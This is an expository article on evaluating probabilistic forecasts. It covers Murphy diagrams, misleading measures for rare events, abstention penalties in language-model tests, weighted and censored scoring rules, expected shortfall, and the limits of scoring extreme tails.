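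Researchers already use the family to evaluate and train AI. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026), AI agents estimate their chance of finishing a task at each step, and one of the scores for those estimates is a version with α = 2 and β = 4. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two other versions as training rewards.

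### Murphy diagrams

A public flood forecast serves farmers, insurers and hospitals, and no single set of weights suits them all. Ehm and colleagues therefore plot a forecaster's mean elementary score at every threshold, so that each user can look up the score at their own threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

Finley's results show how much the threshold matters. The table gives the total elementary score over the 2,803 occasions for three policies: always taking a precaution, never taking one, and taking one whenever Finley forecast a tornado.

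| Decision threshold | Always | Never | Follow Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| 1.8% | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| 10% | 275 | 46 | 28 |
| 50% | 1,376 | 25.5 | 47.5 |

Following Finley is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 0.9% and 28%. Gilbert's criticism, that never forecasting a tornado would have produced fewer errors, is correct for someone with a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 0.1%, constant precautions are better than following Finley, because the 23 missed tornadoes would do far more harm than the precautions.

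A forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. In the solar flare data that Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean agency's at every threshold. When two curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the user. Chance can also make curves cross, especially at low thresholds, where a few missed events determine most of the score. Ehm and colleagues therefore add confidence bands to the difference between curves.

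Weather researchers often report a related measure, relative economic value, which is the share of avoidable cost that a forecast saves. The baseline is a user who knows only the base rate and so always or never takes the precaution, whichever is cheaper. At a threshold of 10%, Finley's forecasts save 39%. At a threshold of 1.8%, the base rate, they save 52%, which equals Peirce's measure of Finley's skill.

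*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that a forecast's value always peaks for users whose threshold equals the base rate. A headline figure for the peak can therefore hide the fact that the forecast is worthless to users who have much more to lose from a miss.

The choice of cutoff can also make a forecast look better than it is. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability cutoff for each type of user and reports the highest value. This shows what a user could gain after learning how to correct the forecasts. A forecaster who always divided the true risk by 100 would score just as well on this measure, but people who believed the stated probabilities would skip precautions they needed.

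### Measures that mislead when events are rare

Suppose an alarm catches 99% of events and goes off in 1% of the cases without one. If events occur once in 10,000 cases, a million cases contain 100 events. The alarm catches 99 of them and also gives 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are correct.

Several common measures make this alarm hard to judge:

- **Accuracy** is 99%, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.
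- **Hit rate**, the share of events caught, is also 99%, but a system that always raised the alarm would score 100%.
- **AUC**, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.99 out of 1. It is the chance that a random case with an event gets a higher forecast than a random case without one, counting ties as half. It doesn't depend on how rare events are.

The alarm can still be worth following even though 99% of its warnings are false. If a precaution costs 1 and an unprevented event costs 1,000, following the alarm costs about 11,000 per million cases, compared with 100,000 for never acting. If the precaution costs 20, following the alarm costs about 203,000, so never acting is better. The alarm's accuracy, hit rate and AUC are the same in both situations.

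Another problem with using AUC for probability forecasts is that it depends only on their order. Dividing every forecast by 1,000 leaves AUC unchanged but could stop everyone from taking precautions. In tests on AI agents, Raghu and colleagues found that recalibrating the stated probabilities could change a proper score substantially while barely affecting the ranking-based measures.

Meteorologists face another difficulty when they compare yes-or-no warnings for increasingly rare events. Hit rates usually fall as events become more extreme, and many traditional measures shrink towards zero whether or not the forecaster has real skill. Ferro and Stephenson proposed a remedy in 2011, the extremal dependence index. With H for the hit rate and F for the share of non-events that get a false alarm, it is

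$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

Higher scores are better, and a forecaster with no skill scores zero. Suppose a forecaster has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1% for heavy storms, and 25% and 0.01% for record storms. Peirce's measure falls from 0.49 to 0.25, which suggests that the forecaster has lost half their skill. The EDI is 0.74 in both cases, because the logarithms of the hit rate and the false alarm rate have both doubled.

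The index helps test whether skill fades as events become rarer. It can't show whether a warning is worth following, because it leaves out the base rate and the costs. The alarm in the earlier example has an EDI above 0.99 whether the precaution costs 1 or 20.

### Penalties for confident wrong answers

Most language-model tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. They propose penalizing wrong answers but not "I don't know", and telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

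A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At 75% it should be 3 points, although the paper prints 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67%.

This is the cost-loss model again, with abstaining as the precaution. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a later wording in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 − t and a wrong answer loses 1, so abstaining has the higher expected score when the chance of being wrong exceeds 1 − t.

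The two wordings lead to the same decisions but weight the targets differently when scores are averaged across several targets. With the original penalties, a wrong answer scores 10 points lower than a correct one at a target of 90%, but only 2 points lower at 50%. With the later wording, the gap is always 1 point. A designer who averages the original scores therefore gives extra weight to the strictest targets, perhaps without meaning to.

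Stating a penalty makes careful answering the best strategy, but a model may not follow that strategy. Moon reports that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 75%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and almost ignoring the penalty for a mistake.

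Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule perfectly. These are small models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to teach models to adapt to the target.

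Testing whether a model follows the stated penalties requires at least two confidence targets. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives eight models the 9-point penalty on engineering problems, but uses only the 90% target, so it can't show whether abstention changes with the target. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a 4-point penalty to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, without telling them about it. That is a reasonable check of how a product behaves for users who want answers only above 80% confidence, but it doesn't test whether the product can follow instructions about risk.

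Asking for a probability alongside each answer avoids some of these problems. An abstention shows only which side of one threshold the model chose, whereas evaluators can score a stated probability at every threshold and use a rule outside the model to make the decision. That rule still depends on good probabilities. Moon tried such a rule with confidence estimates calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another. At a target of 75%, it did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as an answer.

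### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Medical triage can cause harm by recommending too little urgency or too much, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error occurs. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported the two errors separately in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies and too much in about 65% of the non-urgent cases.

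With separate rates for misses and false alarms, a health service can plug in its own patient numbers and its own estimate of the harm from each error. Suppose it hears from 10 people with emergencies and 500 with nothing urgent. At those rates, the tool would miss about 5 emergencies and send about 325 people for care they didn't need. The missed emergencies do more harm in total if each is at least 63 times as harmful as a needless referral, which seems very likely for a condition that can kill within hours. With one emergency instead of ten, a miss would have to be about 625 times as harmful. The study's overall accuracy figure can't be used for this calculation, because it depends on the mix of cases the researchers wrote.

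The two rates also suggest that more caution alone wouldn't fix the tool. Moving every recommendation up a level would catch more emergencies but also add needless referrals. A tool that favours the middle options makes both errors, yet its average level of urgency can look about right. If the tool also gave the probability that a patient needed emergency care, evaluators could draw a Murphy diagram, and each service could set a threshold based on how it weighs missed emergencies against needless referrals.

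## Scoring forecasts of losses whose size varies widely

The cost-loss model requires knowing how large the loss from a missed event would be, and nobody can know that in advance for a war, a pandemic or a market crash. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that skill at forecasting yes-or-no questions therefore does not necessarily carry over to judging such losses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments relied on such questions, has defended their value.

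### The dispute over yes-or-no forecasts

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The two positions can be consistent, though the trader's manager sees a contradiction. If the market has a 90% chance of gaining 1% and a 10% chance of losing 20%, it will probably rise, but its average return is −1.1%.

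The same gap appears when someone estimates a risk by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the size of a typical one. Write P(x) for the chance that a loss exceeds x. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from all cases above a threshold K into two parts:

$$K\,P(K) + \int_K^\infty P(x)\,dx$$

The first part is the chance of passing the threshold times the loss at the threshold. The integral adds the amount by which losses exceed the threshold. For a normal distribution, the integral adds little. At a threshold that 1% of losses exceed, the total is about 1.14 times the first part, and this ratio falls towards 1 as the threshold rises. The ratio doesn't fall for a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks as a power of x. For the Pareto distribution that fits the observation that 20% of Italians owned 80% of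 the land, the total is more than seven times the first part, however high the threshold.

The chance of a large outcome and the expected payoff from it can move in opposite directions. Taleb's example is a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few huge ones, whose average stays at 100 while its spread parameter rises from 1 to 2. The chance of exceeding 100 falls from 31% to 16%, so anyone tracking only the probability would think large outcomes mattered half as much as before, but the contribution of those cases to the average rises from 69 to 84.

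Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. They were replying to a paper in which Taleb and two co-authors called the tournament research a "masquerade". The tournaments' sponsor, a US intelligence research agency, wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers aimed for events with a probability between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its various competitors.

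Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect these gains to fade towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where this happens. But they argue that Taleb still needs probabilities, because he wants society to take precautions against systemic risks and dismiss frivolous ones, and somebody has to judge which are which. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues reply by asking whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

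Taleb is right that a good record on questions in the 10–90% range doesn't show that someone can judge the size of a catastrophe. The further claim that skill at estimating P(K) gives "no information" about the expected loss is too strong, because both parts of the formula consist of yes-or-no probabilities. Someone who knew the chance of exceeding each threshold could calculate the expected loss exactly. The problem is asking about only one threshold. Taleb is also right that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets, but a forecast of the full distribution supplies all those probabilities at once. Tetlock and colleagues agree that assessing extreme risks requires full distributions and scores suited to the decision-maker's stakes.

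### Why the ordinary CRPS can prefer the wrong forecaster

Forecasting a full distribution doesn't help much if the score gives little weight to its upper end. Suppose a loss can be 0, 10 or 100. Forecaster A gives the true probability of each amount, while B and C each make one mistake.

| | No loss | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.9 |
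| B | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| C | 85% | 14% | 1% | 2.4 |

B is exactly right about the chance of a loss but understates the chance of a large one tenfold. C is right about the chance of a large loss but somewhat overstates the chance of a small one. An insurer that set its premium at B's expected loss would collect 57% of what it needed, while one that used C's would collect 26% too much.

The excess CRPS is the squared error in the forecast probability at each threshold, added up over all thresholds. B's probabilities are off by 0.9 percentage points for thresholds from 10 to 100, and C's are off by 5 points for thresholds from 0 to 10:

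$$\text{B: } 0.009^2 \times 90 = 0.0073 \qquad \text{C: } 0.05^2 \times 10 = 0.025$$

So B scores much better. Its error covers a range nine times as wide, but because errors are squared, an error of 5 points counts about 31 times as much as an error of 0.9 points.

The log score puts C slightly ahead, with an excess of 0.012 against 0.014, but neither score would change if the largest loss were 11 or 10,000,000 instead of 100.

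### Scores that emphasize large losses

With a weight w(x) on each threshold x, the formula for the threshold-weighted CRPS is

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

If only thresholds from 10 upward count, C has an excess score of 0 and B still has 0.0073, so C wins.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple way to compute this score when all the weight lies above a cutoff t. The evaluator raises every value below t to t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies the ordinary CRPS. Suppose a weather model issues five equally likely rainfall scenarios of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 mm, and the cutoff is 50 mm. The scenarios become 50, 50, 50, 60 and 80 mm. If 70 mm falls, the score is 10.4 mm. If only 20 mm falls, the outcome also becomes 50 mm and the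 score is 2.4 mm, a modest penalty for the two heavy-rain scenarios that didn't happen.

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, adapted the log score instead. Let f be the forecast density, or simply the forecast probability if there are only a few possible losses, and let the weights w lie between 0 and 1. Then define

$$p_w = \int w(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

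If the weight is 1 for losses above a cutoff and 0 for the rest, p_w is the stated chance of exceeding the cutoff. The censored likelihood score is

$$-w(y)\log f(y) - (1-w(y))\log(1-p_w)$$

If the loss exceeds such a cutoff, the forecast gets the ordinary log score. After a smaller loss or none, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster gave to the loss staying below the cutoff.

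The conditional likelihood score is

$$-w(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{p_w}$$

It is zero whenever the loss stays below the cutoff. When the loss is above it, the evaluator rescales the forecast as though the forecaster had known that a large loss was coming. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, extended this to any proper score S. Their conditional score applies S to the reweighted forecast density f_w:

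$$w(y)\,S(f_w,y), \qquad f_w(x)=\frac{w(x)f(x)}{p_w}$$

#### What each score leaves out

With all the weight above a cutoff t, none of these scores is strictly proper, because each leaves part of the forecast unchecked:

| Score | Part of the forecast that doesn't affect it |
|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | How the probability below t is divided up |
| Censored likelihood | How the probability below t is divided up |
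| Conditional score | How the probability below t is divided up, and the chance of exceeding t |

The last of these gaps can hide a large error. Suppose a forecaster D gives a 50% chance of no loss, 45% of a loss of 10 and 5% of a loss of 100. D overstates the probability of each loss fivefold but gets the ratio between the two probabilities right. A conditional score that covers any loss above zero rates D as perfect, while the censored likelihood score for the same region gives D an excess of 0.37, about 25 times B's.

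Holzmann and Klar proved that adding a strictly proper score for the yes-or-no question "Will the loss fall in the region?" fixes this. The combined score is *strictly locally proper*, which means that only a forecast that is correct throughout the region, including the region's total probability, gets the best expected score. Adding the log score for the yes-or-no question to the conditional likelihood score gives the censored likelihood score.

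Anyone implementing this method should add the Brier score whether or not the large loss happens. Allen and colleagues print a version that adds it to a conditional CRPS only when the outcome stays below the cutoff. Under that version, a forecaster could lower the expected penalty by moving the stated chance of a large loss towards zero.

A yes-or-no score still doesn't check how the forecast divides the probability below the cutoff. Adding an ordinary CRPS or log score for the whole forecast checks this and makes the total score strictly proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some positive weight. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows this in a more general form.

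#### Which one to use

Allen, Bhend and colleagues recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS for high-impact weather, mostly for practical reasons. Weather forecasts often consist of a few dozen scenarios, and when the event is rare, often none of them passes the cutoff. The conditional score is then undefined because there is nothing to rescale, but the threshold-weighted CRPS can still be computed. It also changes smoothly with the outcome, whereas the conditional score can jump when a river rises one centimetre past the cutoff.

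The censored likelihood score suits forecasts that come with a density, and it is much more sensitive to a tiny probability that is wrong by a large factor. Censoring also works with other scores. *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) finds that scoring a censored forecast keeps more information than scoring a conditional one, which helps tests distinguish between forecasters.

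The choice can change which model scores best. Holzmann and Klar compared models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index over 1,505 days. A model that allowed for heavy-tailed shocks beat one with normally distributed shocks on the ordinary log score, with a test statistic of 3.3 (values beyond about 2 are unlikely to be chance). It also won on the censored likelihood score for the worst 12% of days. For the best 14% of days, the normal model scored better, with a test statistic of 3.9 on the conditional likelihood score, 1.8 on the censored one and only 0.1 on the threshold-weighted CRPS. A bank worried about losses and a trader who has bet on a fall in prices might therefore choose different models.

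Some statisticians doubt that weighting helps identify the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues note that if one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, a test based on the ordinary log score comes close to the best possible test, and in their simulations weighted scores generally did no better. Holzmann and Klar answer that the user may not want the forecast that is best overall. A flood agency can use a model that forecasts droughts poorly. Serving a user's particular needs seems the better reason for weighting, since real forecasts are never exactly right and usually have different strengths.

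### Choosing the threshold and the weights

A threshold can be based on past outcomes, such as the level that rainfall exceeded on 1% of days, or on the point where damage begins, such as the height of a levee. Thresholds based on past outcomes are useful for comparing many places with different climates. For a single place where people know what gets damaged, the point where damage begins is more relevant. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, advise that the user of the forecasts, rather than the forecaster, should choose the weights. The user should also choose before seeing any scores, since the threshold can determine which forecaster scores best.

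A cutoff with no weight below it treats a river one centimetre under the levee like a dry riverbed. A smooth weight avoids this. One common choice rises along the curve of a normal distribution function Φ:

$$w(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-r}{s}\right)$$

The weight is 50% at r, and s controls how quickly it rises. With r at 5 metres and s at half a metre, a threshold of 4 metres gets a weight of 2% and one of 6 metres gets 98%. Every threshold has a positive weight, so the threshold-weighted CRPS is strictly proper.

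Smooth weights can also widen the score gap between forecasters with useful knowledge and those without it. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the forecaster who knew the signal scored only about 5% better under a cutoff than the one who knew only the long-run distribution. With a smooth weight centred on the same threshold, the gap was about 15%, and the extremist still did far worse than both.

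Another option is to keep a weight of 1 everywhere and add more above the threshold, but the amount added can change the ranking. In the example with three possible losses, C overtakes B only if thresholds above 10 count at least 3.4 times as much as those below. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues mention two weights from earlier work, one that adds 1 above the threshold u and one that adds u. Adding 1 leaves B ahead, while adding u, which is 10 here, puts C ahead. But the result of adding u depends on the units. If the same losses are recorded as 0, 1 and 10, u is 1 and B is ahead again.

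If the user can estimate damage, a less arbitrary method is to set the weight at each river level to the extra damage from one more centimetre of water. The threshold-weighted CRPS for the river level then equals the ordinary CRPS for the damage in dollars, because weighting thresholds is equivalent to transforming the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. For example, if the river does no damage below 5 metres, 100,000 dollars of damage per centimetre between 5 and 6 metres, and 500,000 dollars per centimetre above 6 metres, the weights are in the ratio 0 to 1 to 5. Adding a small constant to every weight makes the score strictly proper.

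### When volatile cases dominate the total

The CRPS has the same units as the quantity it scores, so places or assets with large swings can dominate an average. Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 2 mm at a dry site and 40 mm at a wet one, and follows a normal distribution at both (an unrealistic assumption that simplifies the arithmetic). A forecaster who predicts twice the true standard deviation at each site makes the same proportional error at both. The excess CRPS is about 0.18 mm at the dry site and 3.7 mm at the wet one, so one wet site counts as much as twenty dry ones. The excess log score is 0.32 at both sites.

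Ólafsdóttir and colleagues call this *scale dependence* and argue that it is undesirable for extreme rainfall, because drains and buildings in each area suit the local climate and accuracy is equally important in every area. For example, 50 mm of rain that would be ordinary in a wet town can be a disaster in a dry one.

The simplest remedy is to divide each case's score by a measure of its usual variability, fixed before the forecasts are made. The forecaster's own stated spread won't do for this on its own, since claiming enormous uncertainty would then lower the penalty. A scaled version of the CRPS, due to Bolin and Wallin, deals with this problem by adding a logarithm:

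$$\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log E|X-X'|$$

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over such draws. The logarithm penalizes forecasts with a wide spread. Forecasting twice the true spread now worsens the score by 0.14 at both rainfall sites. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues built a threshold-weighted version that treats different scales equally within the region of interest.

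Whether to rescale depends on who bears the losses. A national insurer that pays for all the damage should probably score forecasts in unscaled dollars, even if losses in a few coastal cities then determine the ranking. A weather service that owes every town a good warning should rescale. Even with rescaling, an average score can't show that a forecaster is right about the far tail, because no average score can test losses far beyond the data.

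### Forecasts that give a single number

Some systems report one number instead of a distribution, and the scoring rule then has to match the quantity requested. Squared error rewards reporting the mean, and absolute error rewards reporting the median. Grading forecasts of "the expected damage" by absolute error therefore encourages forecasters to report the median, which is zero in the example with three possible losses.

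Squared error is the right match for the expected loss, but huge outcomes make it very noisy. In the same example, the mean squared errors of B and C are about 106.0 and 105.6. C is closer to the true mean, but the difference is tiny compared with the squared errors of nearly 10,000 that both get whenever the large loss occurs. (Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error puts the emphasis on high values while still rewarding an honest mean.)

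#### Quantiles

A quantile forecast names the level that the loss will stay below with a given probability α. For a forecast q, the usual score is

$$Q_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q\end{cases}$$

For a 99% quantile, each dollar of underestimation is penalized 99 times as heavily as a dollar of overestimation. Raising the α-quantile forecast q by one dollar reduces the penalty by α if the loss turns out higher and increases it by 1 − α if the loss turns out lower. The expected effects balance when the loss has probability α of falling below q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantile they believe.

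Banks call a high quantile of their losses *value at risk*. Its weakness is that it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. A, B and C all give 10 as the 95% quantile, and so would a forecaster who thought the largest loss was 10 million.

Quantiles are also very sensitive to small errors in probability when losses have heavy tails, as Taleb and colleagues stress. Suppose a user asks for the level that losses exceed 1% of the time, and someone reports the level they exceed 0.5% of the time. The answer is 11% too high if losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but 82% too high if they follow the Pareto distribution that fits the 80/20 pattern.

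#### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In the example, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of losing 100 and a 4% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 28. C also gives 28, but B gives only 11.8, a mistake that doesn't show up in value at risk.

No score for expected shortfall alone can make the true value the unique best answer. For example, suppose we measure expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst half of cases. One business always loses 10, and another loses 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so both have an expected shortfall of 10. A fair coin decides which business an investor gets. A score that made 10 the unique best answer for each business would also make 10 the unique best answer for the coin toss, because any answer's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected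 scores for the two businesses. But the investor has a 12.5% chance of losing 20 and a 50% chance of losing 10, so the true expected shortfall is 12.5.

The solution is to ask for the quantile as well. Let q be the forecast of the quantile and e the forecast of the expected shortfall, and define

$$Z=q+\frac{\max(y-q,\,0)}{1-\alpha}$$

The average of Z is lowest when q is the true quantile, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall. For losses with a positive expected shortfall, one proper score for the pair is

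$$S(q,e,y)=\log e+\frac{Z}{e}$$

For any value of e, the forecaster does best by minimising the average of Z, which means reporting the true quantile. The expected score is then lowest when e equals the expected shortfall. In the example, B and C both report a 95% quantile of 10, but C's expected score is lower (4.33 against 4.84), so the joint score favours C, who got the large loss right.

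## Checking forecasts of the most extreme outcomes

Weights can shift a score's emphasis towards large losses, but they can't make it reliable for the very largest ones. A forecast's upper tail is the set of probabilities it gives to very large outcomes. The tail is thin if those probabilities fall quickly as the outcomes grow, as in a normal distribution, and heavy if they fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. If the true tail is heavy, a forecast with a thin tail can understate the chance of a catastrophe a thousandfold with hardly any effect on its average score.

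### Different tails, nearly the same score

Suppose a company's daily losses exceed 100 million dollars on one day in a thousand, and average 150 million on those days. A forecast gets every probability right up to 100 million but treats larger losses as practically impossible. It therefore underestimates the average daily loss by 50,000 dollars, yet its expected CRPS is at most 50 dollars worse than a perfect forecast's.

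The reason is that the CRPS squares errors in probability, and above 100 million dollars the error can't exceed 0.1%. With P(x) for the true chance that a loss exceeds x, and K for 100 million, the excess score is at most

$$\int_K^\infty P(x)^2\,dx \;\le\; P(K)\int_K^\infty P(x)\,dx = 0.001 \times 50{,}000 = 50$$

A threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only thresholds above 50 million gives the same result. Making the weights a thousand times larger would raise the penalty to 50,000 dollars, but another forecaster could then make the same mistake further out in the tail, where P(K) is smaller. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) proved in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* that for any fixed weights that keep the expected score finite, some forecast with the wrong kind of tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

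The CRPS can also give the same expected score to two forecasts that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose losses follow a Pareto-type distribution and exceed 10 million dollars on one day in a thousand. According to a formula in the same paper, a forecast that puts this one-in-a-thousand level at about 4 million can have the same expected CRPS as one that puts it at about 21 million. Both score worse than the true distribution (0.68 against 0.58), but the score doesn't show which one would leave the company short of money.

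### A limit on every proper score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that no proper score with finite expected values can assess the tail properties of a forecast. This includes the log score, even though it is harsher than the CRPS on small probabilities.

Their proof mixes a tiny amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into the truth. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and M a mixture that follows H with a small probability λ and G otherwise. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B. If outcomes followed M, forecasting M would have to score at least as well as forecasting G:

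$$(1-\lambda)\,S(M,G)+\lambda\,S(M,H)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,S(G,G)+\lambda\,S(G,H)$$

If outcomes followed H, no forecast could beat H, so S(M, H) is at least S(H, H). Combining the two inequalities gives

$$S(M,G)-S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[S(G,H)-S(H,H)\big]$$

The left side is the penalty for forecasting the mixture instead of the truth. The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty shrinks to zero as λ does. But the mixture's tail is heavy for every λ above zero, because nearly all the probability above a high enough threshold comes from H.

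For example, suppose the true chance of losing more than x million dollars in a day is e^(−x), and H makes it 1/(1 + x)². With λ at 0.1%, the chances are:

| Loss above | Truth | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 148 |
| 10 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 18,650 |
| 20 million | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 441,000 |

The mixture overstates the chance of losing more than $20 million by a factor of 1,100. Yet its expected CRPS is only about three cents worse than the true distribution's, which is $500,000. Its expected log score is at most 0.001 worse, because its density is never below 99.9% of the true density.

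Asking directly for a property of the tail, such as the largest possible loss, doesn't help. If two distributions have largest possible losses of 10 and 100, any mixture of them has a largest possible loss of 100. An answer's expected score for the mixture is a weighted average of its expected scores for the two distributions. If the mixture contains little enough of the second distribution, the wrong answer, 10, therefore scores better than 100. Asking for a quantile as well solved a similar problem for expected shortfall. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite number of extra questions solves the problem for the largest possible loss or for the rate at which a heavy tail shrinks.

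Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using many scores at once fails too. Suppose a set of scores always penalized forecasts with too heavy a tail by at least some minimum amount. Its penalties for forecasts with too thin a tail would then have no upper limit, however slight the error. The set would be useless for ranking forecasts in practice, because all real forecasts are imperfect.

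### Comparisons at a fixed threshold

Evaluators can still compare forecasts at a threshold chosen in advance. The true distribution and the mixture give different chances of losing more than $10 million, so a strictly proper score for that yes-or-no question would separate them with enough data. Evaluators can also score a forecast of the whole tail. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) describes a score for which the only best answer is a true quantile together with the true distribution beyond it, such as the distribution of the worst 1% of outcomes. But no score can guarantee a noticeable penalty for every possible error in the tail, since the error may lie far beyond any threshold that noticeably affects the score.

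This is enough for many users. Someone who owns a levee cares about water levels near its top, and Brehmer and Strokorb themselves note that people often need a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which scores handle better. The limit matters most to people who extrapolate, for instance from fifty years of floods to the thousand-year flood.

Even with fixed thresholds, the choice of threshold can change which forecaster scores better. Taillardat and colleagues simulated one forecaster who knew each day's risk but inflated every forecast by 50%, and another who knew only the long-run distribution. The exaggerating forecaster had the better threshold-weighted CRPS until the threshold reached roughly the top 4% of outcomes, after which the other scored better. They suggest studying the distribution of a forecaster's scores after extreme outcomes instead of averaging them. But the exaggerating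 forecaster also ranked first on this measure in their simulation and had to be excluded for being miscalibrated, so any such method needs a separate check on calibration.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose a calibration check for the tail alone. It has two parts:

- **Occurrence:** outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply.
- **Severity:** when outcomes do exceed it, the sizes of the excesses match the forecasts.

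Their formal definition of tail calibration lets the threshold rise towards the highest possible outcome. Real datasets have no observations close to that limit, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) defines tail calibration at a fixed threshold instead.

Checking severity is harder than checking occurrence because every day has a different forecast. The solution is to record where each outcome falls within that day's forecast. For an outcome y above a threshold t, the position is

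$$z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x. Suppose a forecast gives a 4% chance of more than 50 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 70 mm, and 70 mm falls. Then z is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, because three-quarters of the probability above 50 mm lay between 50 and 70 mm. If the forecasts are right about severity, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values bunched near 1 mean that the extremes were worse than forecast, so the forecast tails are too thin.

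A single plot combines the two parts:

1. Choose a threshold t.
2. Add up the forecast chances of exceeding t over all cases, including those where nothing happened. This is the expected number of exceedances.
3. Compute z for each case where the outcome did exceed t.
4. For each value u between 0 and 1, count the exceedances with z no greater than u, and divide by the expected number from step 2.
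5. Plot the result against u, and repeat with higher thresholds.

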